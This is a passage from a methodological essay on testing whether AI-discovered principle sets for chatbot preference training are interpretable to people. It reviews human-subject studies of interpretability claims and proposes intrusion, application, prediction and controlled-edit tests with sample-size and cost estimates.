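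Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification, although the instructions asked only for paths that obeyed it. People also reached wrong conclusions from paths that did obey it. When a specification was invalid, those who answered incorrectly were *more* likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had found three permitted paths that won and missed the one that lost. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and was trying to get caught.

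The experiment tested one session of guided practice, so longer training might still help. Hurley and colleagues also point out that checking every possible consequence of a set of rules is an especially demanding use of interpretability.

Voting on a preference pair is easier because the reader has to consider only two responses. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, and accuracy was higher there, though the comparison is rough because those people had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. But a manager who approves a list of principles for training a chatbot has a task more like the robot task, because the manager has to imagine responses that would satisfy every principle and still be bad. For example, the harmless-sounding principle "Select the response that is more polite and detailed"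 could favour courteous, thorough instructions for stalking a former partner.

### Benefits that did not appear

A claim of interpretability can also fail when people can use the object but don't gain what its developers expected. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with about 3,800 people.

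Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula that adds up an amount for each feature. In the main design, some were given a formula with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others were given one with eight. Half could see the numbers in the formula, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas nearly always gave the same rounded predictions, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

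They measured three things that people commonly expect from an interpretable model.

- **Can people predict its output?** Those who saw the numbers in the two-feature formula did this best. Those who saw the numbers in the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no numbers at all.
- **Do people follow it when it is right?** Visible numbers in a short formula made no significant difference. People with a model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.
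- **Do people notice when it is wrong?** The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the numbers stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harmful effect disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but not for people who also saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, guessing the model's prediction beforehand may also have raised people's estimates.

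People could predict what the short, visible formula would do, so it was interpretable in the sense called "usable" for principle sets. But this did not make them better at spotting its mistakes. Someone reviewing a chatbot's choices against a list of principles could have the same trouble and miss something strange that no principle mentions. The poor result for the visible eight-feature formula is also a reason to test long lists separately from short ones, although eight numerical weights are harder to use than eight sentences.

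Some claimed improvements do hold up when people test them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) claimed that, in networks that process images, the features found by sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. The researchers mixed features and neurons together, hid which was which, and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated them, and both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

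In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), an automated score gave a new type of autoencoder a small advantage over one of the two others tested. But five people, who made 405 ratings, found all three types about equally interpretable. With only 135 ratings per type, the margin of error was about eight percentage points either way, so the raters could easily have missed a small improvement. The researchers concluded only that the types were similar. Topic modellers were often less careful, and Hoyle and colleagues showed that differences in coherence scores often don't match any difference in people's answers.

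### Features that made no sense

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues asked people to describe neurons and sparse autoencoder features from a small language model and rate how interpretable each was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8.

The researchers also collected ratings for the 30 features that most affected the model's behaviour on each of two tasks. These ratings averaged 62.3 for a grammar task and 81.5 for a task about people's professions. Although the researchers chose these features for their influence rather than their clarity, a reader who saw only the ratings for the professions task would have a much better impression of the method than the ratings for random features justify.

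The paper calls the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers recruited from an online community interested in AI safety. They often described a feature by its subject, such as text about politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A person can therefore find a feature clear and still be wrong about what it responds to.

An average of 52.8 could come from features that were all moderately clear or from a mixture of excellent and hopeless ones, so calculating a failure rate requires a cut-off. In *Llama Scope* (2024), GPT-4o rated 768 features of a larger model from 1 to 5, and about 10% got a 1, meaning incomprehensible. The researchers checked some of the features by hand and got a consistent result. But a feature with a clear overall pattern and "quite a few" exceptions got a 3, which a stricter developer might also count as a failure.

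The failure rate also depends on which items researchers include. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors rated 30 random features from each autoencoder, leaving out dead features, which did not activate once in 100,000 inputs. Excluding them is sensible, because nobody can interpret a feature that never activates, but it raises the success rate. If 30% of an autoencoder's features were dead and people could interpret 80% of the rest, the success rate would be 80% of live features but only 56% of all features. Programs that discover principles also discard candidates that rarely apply, so the failure rate for a finished list would be a poor estimate of the rate for the raw candidates.

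Newer work has produced better ways to diagnose failures but few new estimates of how often they occur. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate features with no consistent pattern from features with a clear pattern that the description misses. Fixing the first problem requires a new autoencoder, while the second needs only a new description. They observe that people usually check around a hundred features by hand, while an autoencoder typically has 16,384 or more. If ten of a hundred randomly chosen features fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

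In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) write that researchers who study image models still rely largely on automated measures or on looking at examples. They compared features with labels that people had already given to images, so they didn't need a new study with participants. Several existing measures did not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, so a good score on them is poor evidence that people would understand the features.

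### Why there is no overall rate

The table lists the main figures, including those from Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the most recent of these studies in which people's answers about features could be right or wrong.

| What could fail | Study | Sample | Result | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim never tested | Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | No human test identified for 99.3% | Not applicable |
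| Claim never tested | Siu and colleagues | 25 papers on temporal logic | No human test in any | Not applicable |
| Task done wrongly | Siu and colleagues | 62 people, 30 specifications each | 55% wrong | 67% wrong |
| Task done wrongly | Hurley and colleagues | About 43 people, 10 specifications each | 35% wrong | 50% wrong |
| Expected benefit absent | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | About 3,800 people, four experiments | Two of three benefits absent | Not applicable |
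| Expected benefit absent | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | The researchers and 16 non-experts | Benefit confirmed | Not applicable |
| Item unclear | Marks and colleagues | Random features, rated by machine learning researchers | Average rating of 52.8 out of 100 | None defined |
| Item unclear | *Llama Scope* | 768 features, rated by GPT-4o and partly checked by people | About 10% incomprehensible | None defined |
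| Item unclear | Paulo and Belrose | 56 features, judged by the researchers | People found the intruder in under 30% of trials for one feature in seven | Intruder found in 20% of trials |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are shares of papers, answers, benefits and features. Even the error rates from the two robot experiments aren't directly comparable, because people chose from three answers in the experiment with a 55% error rate and from two in the one with a 35% error rate. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.18 and 0.30, but the experiments also used different specifications. Ratings can't be corrected this way because they have no right answer.

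The published figures are also a biased sample of the tests researchers have run or could run. A team that tests its own method and gets a bad result may change the method or leave the test out of the paper. Suppose 100 teams test their claims and half fail. If every successful team publishes but only one in five of the others does, readers will see 50 successes and 10 failures, a failure rate of 17% instead of 50%. Nobody knows the real numbers for interpretability.

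Other choices push the failure rate up. Siu and colleagues tested a claim they thought the field had accepted too easily, and they chose a demanding task. Siu also co-wrote the follow-up experiment and the survey of 18,254 papers, so these three sources are less independent than they appear. A different group with an easier task might have found fewer failures, though this is no reason to dismiss the results, which the researchers reported in detail.

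### Is there a rate for principle sets?

Neither the developers of the main discovery methods nor Bell and colleagues report how often people fail to understand or correctly apply a discovered principle. The closest figure to a failure rate is zero out of 47 descriptions, from Movva and colleagues' "sniff test". Even if those descriptions were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. More importantly, the figure counts descriptions that were disapproved of, rather than mistakes in understanding or applying them.

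Bell and colleagues' clarity ratings don't give a failure rate either. They averaged above 4 out of 5, but there is no agreed cut-off for failure. Clifford and colleagues measured how often votes on the same principle differ, but the voters were language models.

Experience with other supposedly interpretable objects suggests that the missing failure rate for principle sets will depend heavily on the task. People may find few principles incomprehensible, because a language model wrote them to be fluent. They will probably make more mistakes when they vote with those principles, and more still when they try to foresee what a whole list would permit. In the robot experiments, participants could read every word of the English versions, but the researchers could infer almost nothing from this about whether participants could check the rules.

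## How could a claim that a principle set is interpretable be tested?

Developers could test this claim by adapting methods researchers already use on topics, network features and formal rules. The design below has four tests, plus an experiment with edited responses. Non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no study that used all four tests on a discovered principle set, though several used something close to one of them.

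Word intrusion, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a topic, can't be applied directly to principles, because a principle is already a fluent sentence. Every reader would find "volcano" if it were inserted into "select the more polite response", because finding it only requires knowing English. The preference pairs that the principle governs may still be a muddled group, so the test has to show people those pairs.

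| Test | What a reader sees | What the reader decides | Result of guessing | Sense of "interpretable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case intrusion | Five pairs: four that one principle decides and one that it does not | Which pair does not belong | 20% correct | Coherent |
| Principle intrusion | One pair and four principles: three said to apply and one that does not | Which principle does not apply | 25% correct | Readable |
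| Application | One principle and a new pair | First response, second response or not applicable | Two readers match 33% of the time | Shared |
| Prediction | A new pair, with the list, an unrelated list or no list | Which response the annotator preferred | 50% correct | Usable |

### Finding the case that does not belong

In a case intrusion test of the principle "Select the response that admits uncertainty" (an invented example), a program draws four pairs on which the machine voted for one of the responses, and puts that response on the left. It adds a fifth pair that the machine marked "not applicable", with its responses in random order. Readers don't see the principle. They learn that in four of the pairs the left response differs from the right one in the same way, and they pick the pair where it doesn't.

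The fifth pair should match the others in subject and length, so that readers have to compare the responses to find it. Similarly, in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 73 people looked for the intruder among images that represented a machine-found concept. The intruder represented a different concept but came from the same class, so people could not find it by class alone. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a version with text, in which people chose among four highlighted examples and three people answered each question.

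The machine's labels are also unreliable. Clifford and colleagues found that a model asked twice whether the same principle applied to the same pair gave the same answer only 87% of the time. If the five labels in an item are independent and each is that stable, all five would stay the same on a second run only about half the time (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Developers should run the machine several times, use only pairs whose labels stay the same, and report how many pairs they dropped, since the remaining pairs are probably easier.

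Suppose 15 readers answer one item, and all of them guess. The probability that at least k are right is

`P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(15, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(15 - j)`, summed from j = k to 15

This gives a 6.1% chance of at least six correct answers and a 1.8% chance of at least seven, so seven is the lowest count that guessing reaches less than 5% of the time. Seven out of 15 (47%, or 0.33 after correction for guessing) is still a poor score and shows only that some readers noticed something.

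The calculation assumes that readers guess independently. But readers who see no theme may all guess the same way, such as by picking the pair with the longest responses. That pair will be the intruder about one time in five, and then all 15 readers will be right. The risk of a false pass on a single item could therefore approach 20%.

Reducing the error caused by differences between items requires more items, not more readers. Suppose readers find a principle's intruder 70% of the time on average, but the rate varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Fifteen answers to one item give an estimate of the average with a standard error of about 23 points. Three answers to each of five items reduce the error to about 14 points with the same total number of answers. With one item, the error stays above 20 points however many people answer.

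A separate group of readers should do the same task with the principle printed above the pairs. If readers succeed without the principle but those who see it do worse, the pairs share a theme that the principle describes wrongly. If both groups of readers fail, the pairs probably don't share a clear theme.

### Finding the principle that does not apply

In a principle intrusion test, the reader sees one preference pair and four principles from the same list. The machine used three of them to vote on the pair and marked the fourth "not applicable". The reader picks the principle that gives no reason to choose either response. With 15 readers, at least eight have to be right, because guessing produces seven or more correct answers 5.7% of the time and eight or more only 1.7%.

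*PrefDisco* (2025) reports a similar check. For each task that a user might bring to a chatbot, annotators saw 20 attributes of a response, ten that an algorithm had selected as relevant and ten that it had selected as irrelevant. They marked each one as relevant or not. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.463, which the paper calls moderate. Annotators in that format can mark everything as relevant. Principle intrusion prevents this by requiring the reader to choose one principle to reject, but a single choice hides cases where the reader would have rejected two. Asking for a second choice, as Morstatter and Liu did with word intrusion, would reveal some of these cases.

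Some lists can't supply enough test items. If many principles rarely apply, as in the AlpacaEval list that Clifford and colleagues examined, few pairs will have three that apply. A principle that applies to nearly every pair can rarely be the intruder. If developers can't test a principle, they should report it as untested, not as passed.

To pass this test, a newcomer has to understand four sentences well enough to identify the irrelevant one. This tests readability more strictly than a clarity rating does. But newcomers don't have to know which response a principle favours, so they could all pass and still disagree about which of two replies is more respectful.

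### Voting on new pairs

The application test reveals this disagreement. It follows *ProxAnn*, except that readers apply a given principle to response pairs instead of forming a category and applying it to documents. Each reader votes for the first response, the second response or "not applicable", without seeing the annotator's choice or anyone else's vote. Readers should be told to use their own interpretation of the principle.

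If a principle applies to one pair in ten, a random sample will consist mostly of pairs on which everyone answers "not applicable". A better sample for each principle might have 20 pairs on which the machine voted and 10 that it marked "not applicable". If five people vote on each pair, each principle needs 150 votes, and a list of ten principles needs 1,500.

Developers should then calculate how often readers agree that the principle applies, and how often those who think it does favour the same response. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compares the response people preferred with the one a model considers, for example, more confident. The software calculates chance-corrected agreement only from pairs where each annotation favours one of the responses, and sets the agreement expected from guessing at 50%. This is reasonable for the paper's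 purpose, but in an application test the same calculation would ignore all disagreement about whether a principle applies, and so would make a vague principle seem more interpretable than it is. The researchers also compared human and AI annotations of such traits before choosing a model as their annotator, which is a partial application test. The traits in their main experiments came from a list they had curated by hand.

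Researchers should report raw agreement alongside chance-corrected agreement. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance-corrected agreement was exactly 0, because anyone who accepts every item will agree 99.5% of the time with someone who accepts 199 of the 200. The annotators disagreed on only one item, but with so few rejections, the check couldn't show whether they would recognise the same faults.

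A test should report the model's votes alongside the readers' votes. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot responses violated items in a rubric, with two people judging each of 90 cases. Pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of cases, or 0.76 after correction for chance. People and the model agreed on 86.7%, or 0.71 after the same correction. The model evidently interpreted that rubric much as people did.

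If agreement on a discovered principle were 0.7 between people but 0.3 between people and the machine, people would be interpreting the principle similarly to one another but not in the way the machine applies it. The list's reconstruction accuracy would then be poor evidence of what the list means to people. If agreement between people were only 0.3 while the machine's votes were consistent, the principle would work for the machine but not as an explanation for readers.

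Some readers should receive a paraphrase of the principles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests using pairs of equivalent principles to see whether people endorse them consistently, and the same method works for votes. This test is especially relevant to Findeis and colleagues' method, which picks its wording at random. If readers of different wordings agree less than readers of the same wording, the choice of wording matters.

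The test should also include principles already known to be clear or vague. Readers applying "Select the longer response" should agree almost perfectly, so a low score would suggest careless readers or confusing instructions. A vague principle such as "Select the response with better energy" (also invented) should score badly. If the discovered principles score no higher than the vague one, it is hard to defend calling them interpretable.

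### Predicting what annotators chose

The prediction test measures whether a list helps people predict an annotator's decisions. Readers see new pairs of responses and guess which one the annotator preferred. One group has the discovered list, one has a list from unrelated data, and one has no list. Each reader should belong to only one group, because someone who has read a list may still remember it when guessing in another group.

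The group without a list is necessary because readers already know much about what people like. GPT-4o did better on ordinary AlpacaEval choices without a list than with one, and the same could happen with people. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a similar control. People tried to spot deceptive reviews with no assistance, with explanations of a model's predictions, or with the predictions. Seeing the predictions was crucial for improving their accuracy. Readers of a principle set should therefore not see the executor's choice, since they could copy it.

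Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, removed the effect of prior knowledge in another way. Participants saw a few of the visual features that an image classifier used to recognise a category, but not the category's name, so they couldn't rely on knowing what the object looks like. They then chose which of three images the classifier would match most strongly to that category. They were right 63% of the time for a classifier that used few features and 36% of the time for one that used many, when guessing would give 33%. The test of principles can't hide the content of a chatbot's response in this way, so it needs the comparison group.

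The unrelated list is necessary because any list may change how people read, for example by making them slow down or pay more attention to style. Suppose readers are right 60% of the time with no list, 64% with an unrelated list and 67% with the discovered one. Only three of the seven percentage points gained with the discovered list would then come from the content of its principles.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues came closest to this test in *Literature Meets Data* (2024). A program generated hypotheses about how to recognise fake hotel reviews and AI-written stories, such as that human writing is more conversational. The researchers asked 60 people to judge 14 texts each, and gave some of the people three of the hypotheses.

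| Task | Correct without hypotheses | Correct with hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written stories | 58.86% | 73.05% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.14% | 64.58% |

Both gains were statistically significant, so rules discovered by a program can help people make decisions. However, the researchers chose the three hypotheses whose removal most hurt a model's performance, so the result doesn't show how useful a typical hypothesis would be. Everyone who received the hypotheses called them helpful, but no group received unrelated hypotheses, so the study doesn't show whether people would call those helpful too.

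The participants also marked which hypotheses they used for each judgement, and on the story task they marked none in only 4% of cases. A test of principles should also ask readers which principles they used, because a principle that readers never use only makes the list longer.

The size of the test depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups, the approximate number of judgements in each is

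`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₂ - p₁)²`

Here `p₁` and `p₂` are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 67% requires about 740 judgements per condition. The rise on AI-written stories would have required about 170, but distinguishing 64% from 67% would require about 3,900.

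These figures assume that every judgement is independent. If each reader makes m judgements whose correctness has a correlation of r, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of `1 + (m - 1) × r`. With 20 judgements per reader and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 740 judgements become about 1,440, or 72 readers per condition and 216 for all three. Showing many readers the same few pairs also makes their judgements correlated, so the test should use many pairs.

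Readers may also fail because the list has no rule for combining principles that conflict. To check for this, developers can ask other readers to judge the same pairs by each principle separately, then calculate what a simple majority of those votes would choose. If that majority predicts the annotators' choices well but readers with the whole list do not, the principles are clear enough but the list needs a rule for combining them.

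### Choosing lists for comparison

A list from a different dataset may not be unrelated, because annotators in many datasets reward detailed answers. To avoid this problem, the developer can make a scrambled list by keeping the same response pairs, randomly reassigning which response in each pair counts as preferred, and running the discovery program again. The new list will be just as fluent and will describe real differences between the responses, but it will have no systematic connection to anyone's preferences. A few rules may still match real preferences by chance, so several scrambled lists are better than one.

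Scrambling is also useful in case intrusion. If a program assembles groups of pairs at random, readers should find the supposed intruder about 20% of the time. If they find it 35% of the time, they are using some other cue, such as its format.

Comparing discovered principles with a hand-written list shows whether discovery produces anything clearer than a person would write. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), crowdworkers wrote rules for 50 puzzles from each of two collections. Each puzzle received one rule from each of three people, and three others compared each of these rules with one written by a language model. The three judges could prefer either rule or call the two equally good or equally bad.

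Keeping writers and judges separate is sensible, but judges of principle sets should use the lists to predict choices instead of rating them. The writers could each read a few hundred of the pairs used for discovery and write ten rules under the same word limit as the program. If judges predict choices equally well with either list, discovery has saved someone several days of reading, but it hasn't produced a list that is easier to understand than a hand-written one.

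### Changing one property at a time

A principle set could pass all four tests without being faithful to the annotators' actual reasons. For example, a principle favouring polite responses could match their choices even if they chose those responses only because they were longer. The annotators' own explanations aren't enough to establish whether the set is faithful, since people have only partial insight into their judgements.

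A controlled edit changes only the property that the principle names. Wong and colleagues used one to test a model that classified comments as toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so the model called it non-toxic. The word must have caused the difference, because nothing else in the comment had changed.

To test a principle about politeness, an editor would make two new versions of a response. One would be more polite, with the same facts, structure and length, and the other would be longer but no more polite. New annotators, recruited in the same way as the original ones, would then choose between each version and an alternative. If they favour the longer version but not the more polite one, the principle was predicting choices because more polite responses tended to be longer.

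Developers can show the edited response in two ways. If they place it next to the original, about 400 judgements are enough to distinguish a 57% preference for the polite version from 50%. But two nearly identical texts make the edit obvious, and people may choose the polite version because they have guessed the purpose of the test. Alternatively, developers can keep the other response from the original pair and have some annotators compare it with the unedited response and others with the edited one. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 57% then takes about 800 judgements for each version, which is four times as many in total as the first method. The second method seems worth the extra judgements for at least the most important principles, because it resembles the original task.

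Edits easily change more than the editor intended. In *PairPref*, the researchers revised situations in 107 of 200 pairs before annotation, and both annotators judged that 16 of the revised pairs now supported the opposite of their original label. Separate readers should therefore describe how each edited response differs from the original before anyone uses it. For some principles, an edit can't change only the intended quality. It is hard to make a response much more detailed without making it longer or removing something else, so a test of "more detailed" will always partly test length or what the editor removed.

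The results should describe the group, not individual annotators. Chen and colleagues found that estimates of how much weight one person gives a feature were poorly reproducible when based on a short history of that person's choices. An edit also shows what influences a choice, which may not be a reason anyone had in mind.

### Sampling, readers and pass marks

Developers shouldn't choose which principles people test. Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest predictors from each of five datasets, dropped three that were not statistically significant, and had outside researchers rate descriptions of the remaining 47. This was a reasonable way to check the most important findings, but it left out weaker features, whose descriptions may be less clear. People can test every principle on a list of ten, but if there are hundreds, developers should draw a random sample.

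A claim about a discovery method also requires testing several lists, from different datasets and repeated runs. If all ten principles on one list pass, the method's true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, even if the ten are a random sample of what it produces. The preference pairs should also vary, so that the test doesn't consist only of easy cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose pairs so that participants saw some options that were close in meaning and some that contrasted strongly.

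The readers should be the kind of people who will use the principle set, and none of them should have helped build it. *Sparks of Explainability* includes people who work in machine learning and people with no expertise in it as participants. A similar comparison would show whether a principle set is interpretable to its developers' colleagues but not to the public.

All the pairs should be new to the discovery program. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, followed a strict version of this rule when testing a way to rewrite unclear criteria for model judges. They split their material by source article or conversation, so that no source appeared in both the development and the test data. They extracted the human labels for the test data only after fixing every condition.

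Testing more principles makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If ten principles are all meaningless and each passes with at least seven correct answers out of 15, the chance that at least one passes is 17%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, which raises the requirement to eight correct answers (a 0.4% chance by guessing). Holm's method, which Han and Kim used, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

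Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests thousands of machine-found concepts at once and limits the chance of more than a chosen number of false discoveries. This method would suit a developer screening hundreds of candidate principles, but it is too lenient for a final list of ten, where two false passes would be a fifth of the list.

A principle can be significantly better than guessing and still be of little use, so developers also need to set a pass mark before they see the results. Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in agreement between models only if Krippendorff's alpha moved by at least 0.05 and the confidence interval excluded zero. On a dataset of dialogues, alpha rose by 0.027 and the interval excluded zero, but they did not count this as an effect. They recorded the plan in their own version-controlled files, not in an outside registry,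 and listed every later change with its date.

On news summaries, rewriting the criteria on which models disagreed most raised the models' agreement with each other (alpha) by 0.069, while rewriting an equal number of other criteria made almost no difference. But the models' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (-0.007, with an interval from -0.037 to 0.021). A developer who revises principles until models agree could end up with a list that people find no easier to interpret the same way.

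A pass mark set relative to the reference principles is more practical than a universal one, which wouldn't make sense because some conversations are harder to judge than others. For example, a discovered principle might pass the application test if its chance-corrected agreement is at least three quarters of the agreement for clear principles on the same material. The fraction is a matter of judgement, but publishing it beforehand prevents a developer from choosing one that the list happens to meet. The report should also include every principle that failed.

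### Cost, experts and machine-only lists

The obvious objection is cost. The table gives a rough estimate for a list of ten principles, based on the average of $12 an hour that Liu, Zhou and colleagues paid and on guesses about how long each answer takes.

| Part of the test | Answers | Minutes each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case intrusion, with and without the principle | 300 | 5 | $300 |
| Principle intrusion | 150 | 3 | $90 |
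| Application | 1,500 | 2 | $600 |
| Prediction, three groups | 4,320 | 2 | $1,730 |
| Controlled edits, shown next to the originals | 4,000 | 2 | $1,600 |

The total is about $4,300, before fees and the work of preparing materials. If models screen the candidates first, only the final list needs this test. Screening is cheap; Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 model judgements. Someone who can't afford the full test could run the application test alone for $600 and claim only that readers share the principles.

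A list for lawyers should be tested on lawyers rather than ordinary readers, and the developer should then call it interpretable to lawyers. Experts are scarce, but small panels can still provide evidence. If six experts each answer one case intrusion item about a principle, four correct answers are enough to reject guessing at the usual threshold, since guessing would produce at least four only 1.7% of the time. The prediction test is harder to run with few people, because each expert would have to make many judgements and the results would depend heavily on who took part.

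Developers don't need these tests if their principles are meant only for machines, for example to train a model, but then they should stop calling the list interpretable. In practice, someone usually has to approve the principles. Bell and colleagues describe their discovered lists as candidates that stakeholders should discuss and ratify, and people can't meaningfully ratify a principle if each of them understands it differently.

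The choice of list also affects how a trained model behaves. Bell and colleagues trained one model on their own list and another on the list from Inverse Constitutional AI, then gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first model's responses and 37% of the second's, although the two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge. Developers could extend the prediction test by showing readers both lists and a response from one of the models, then asking them to guess which list that model was trained on.
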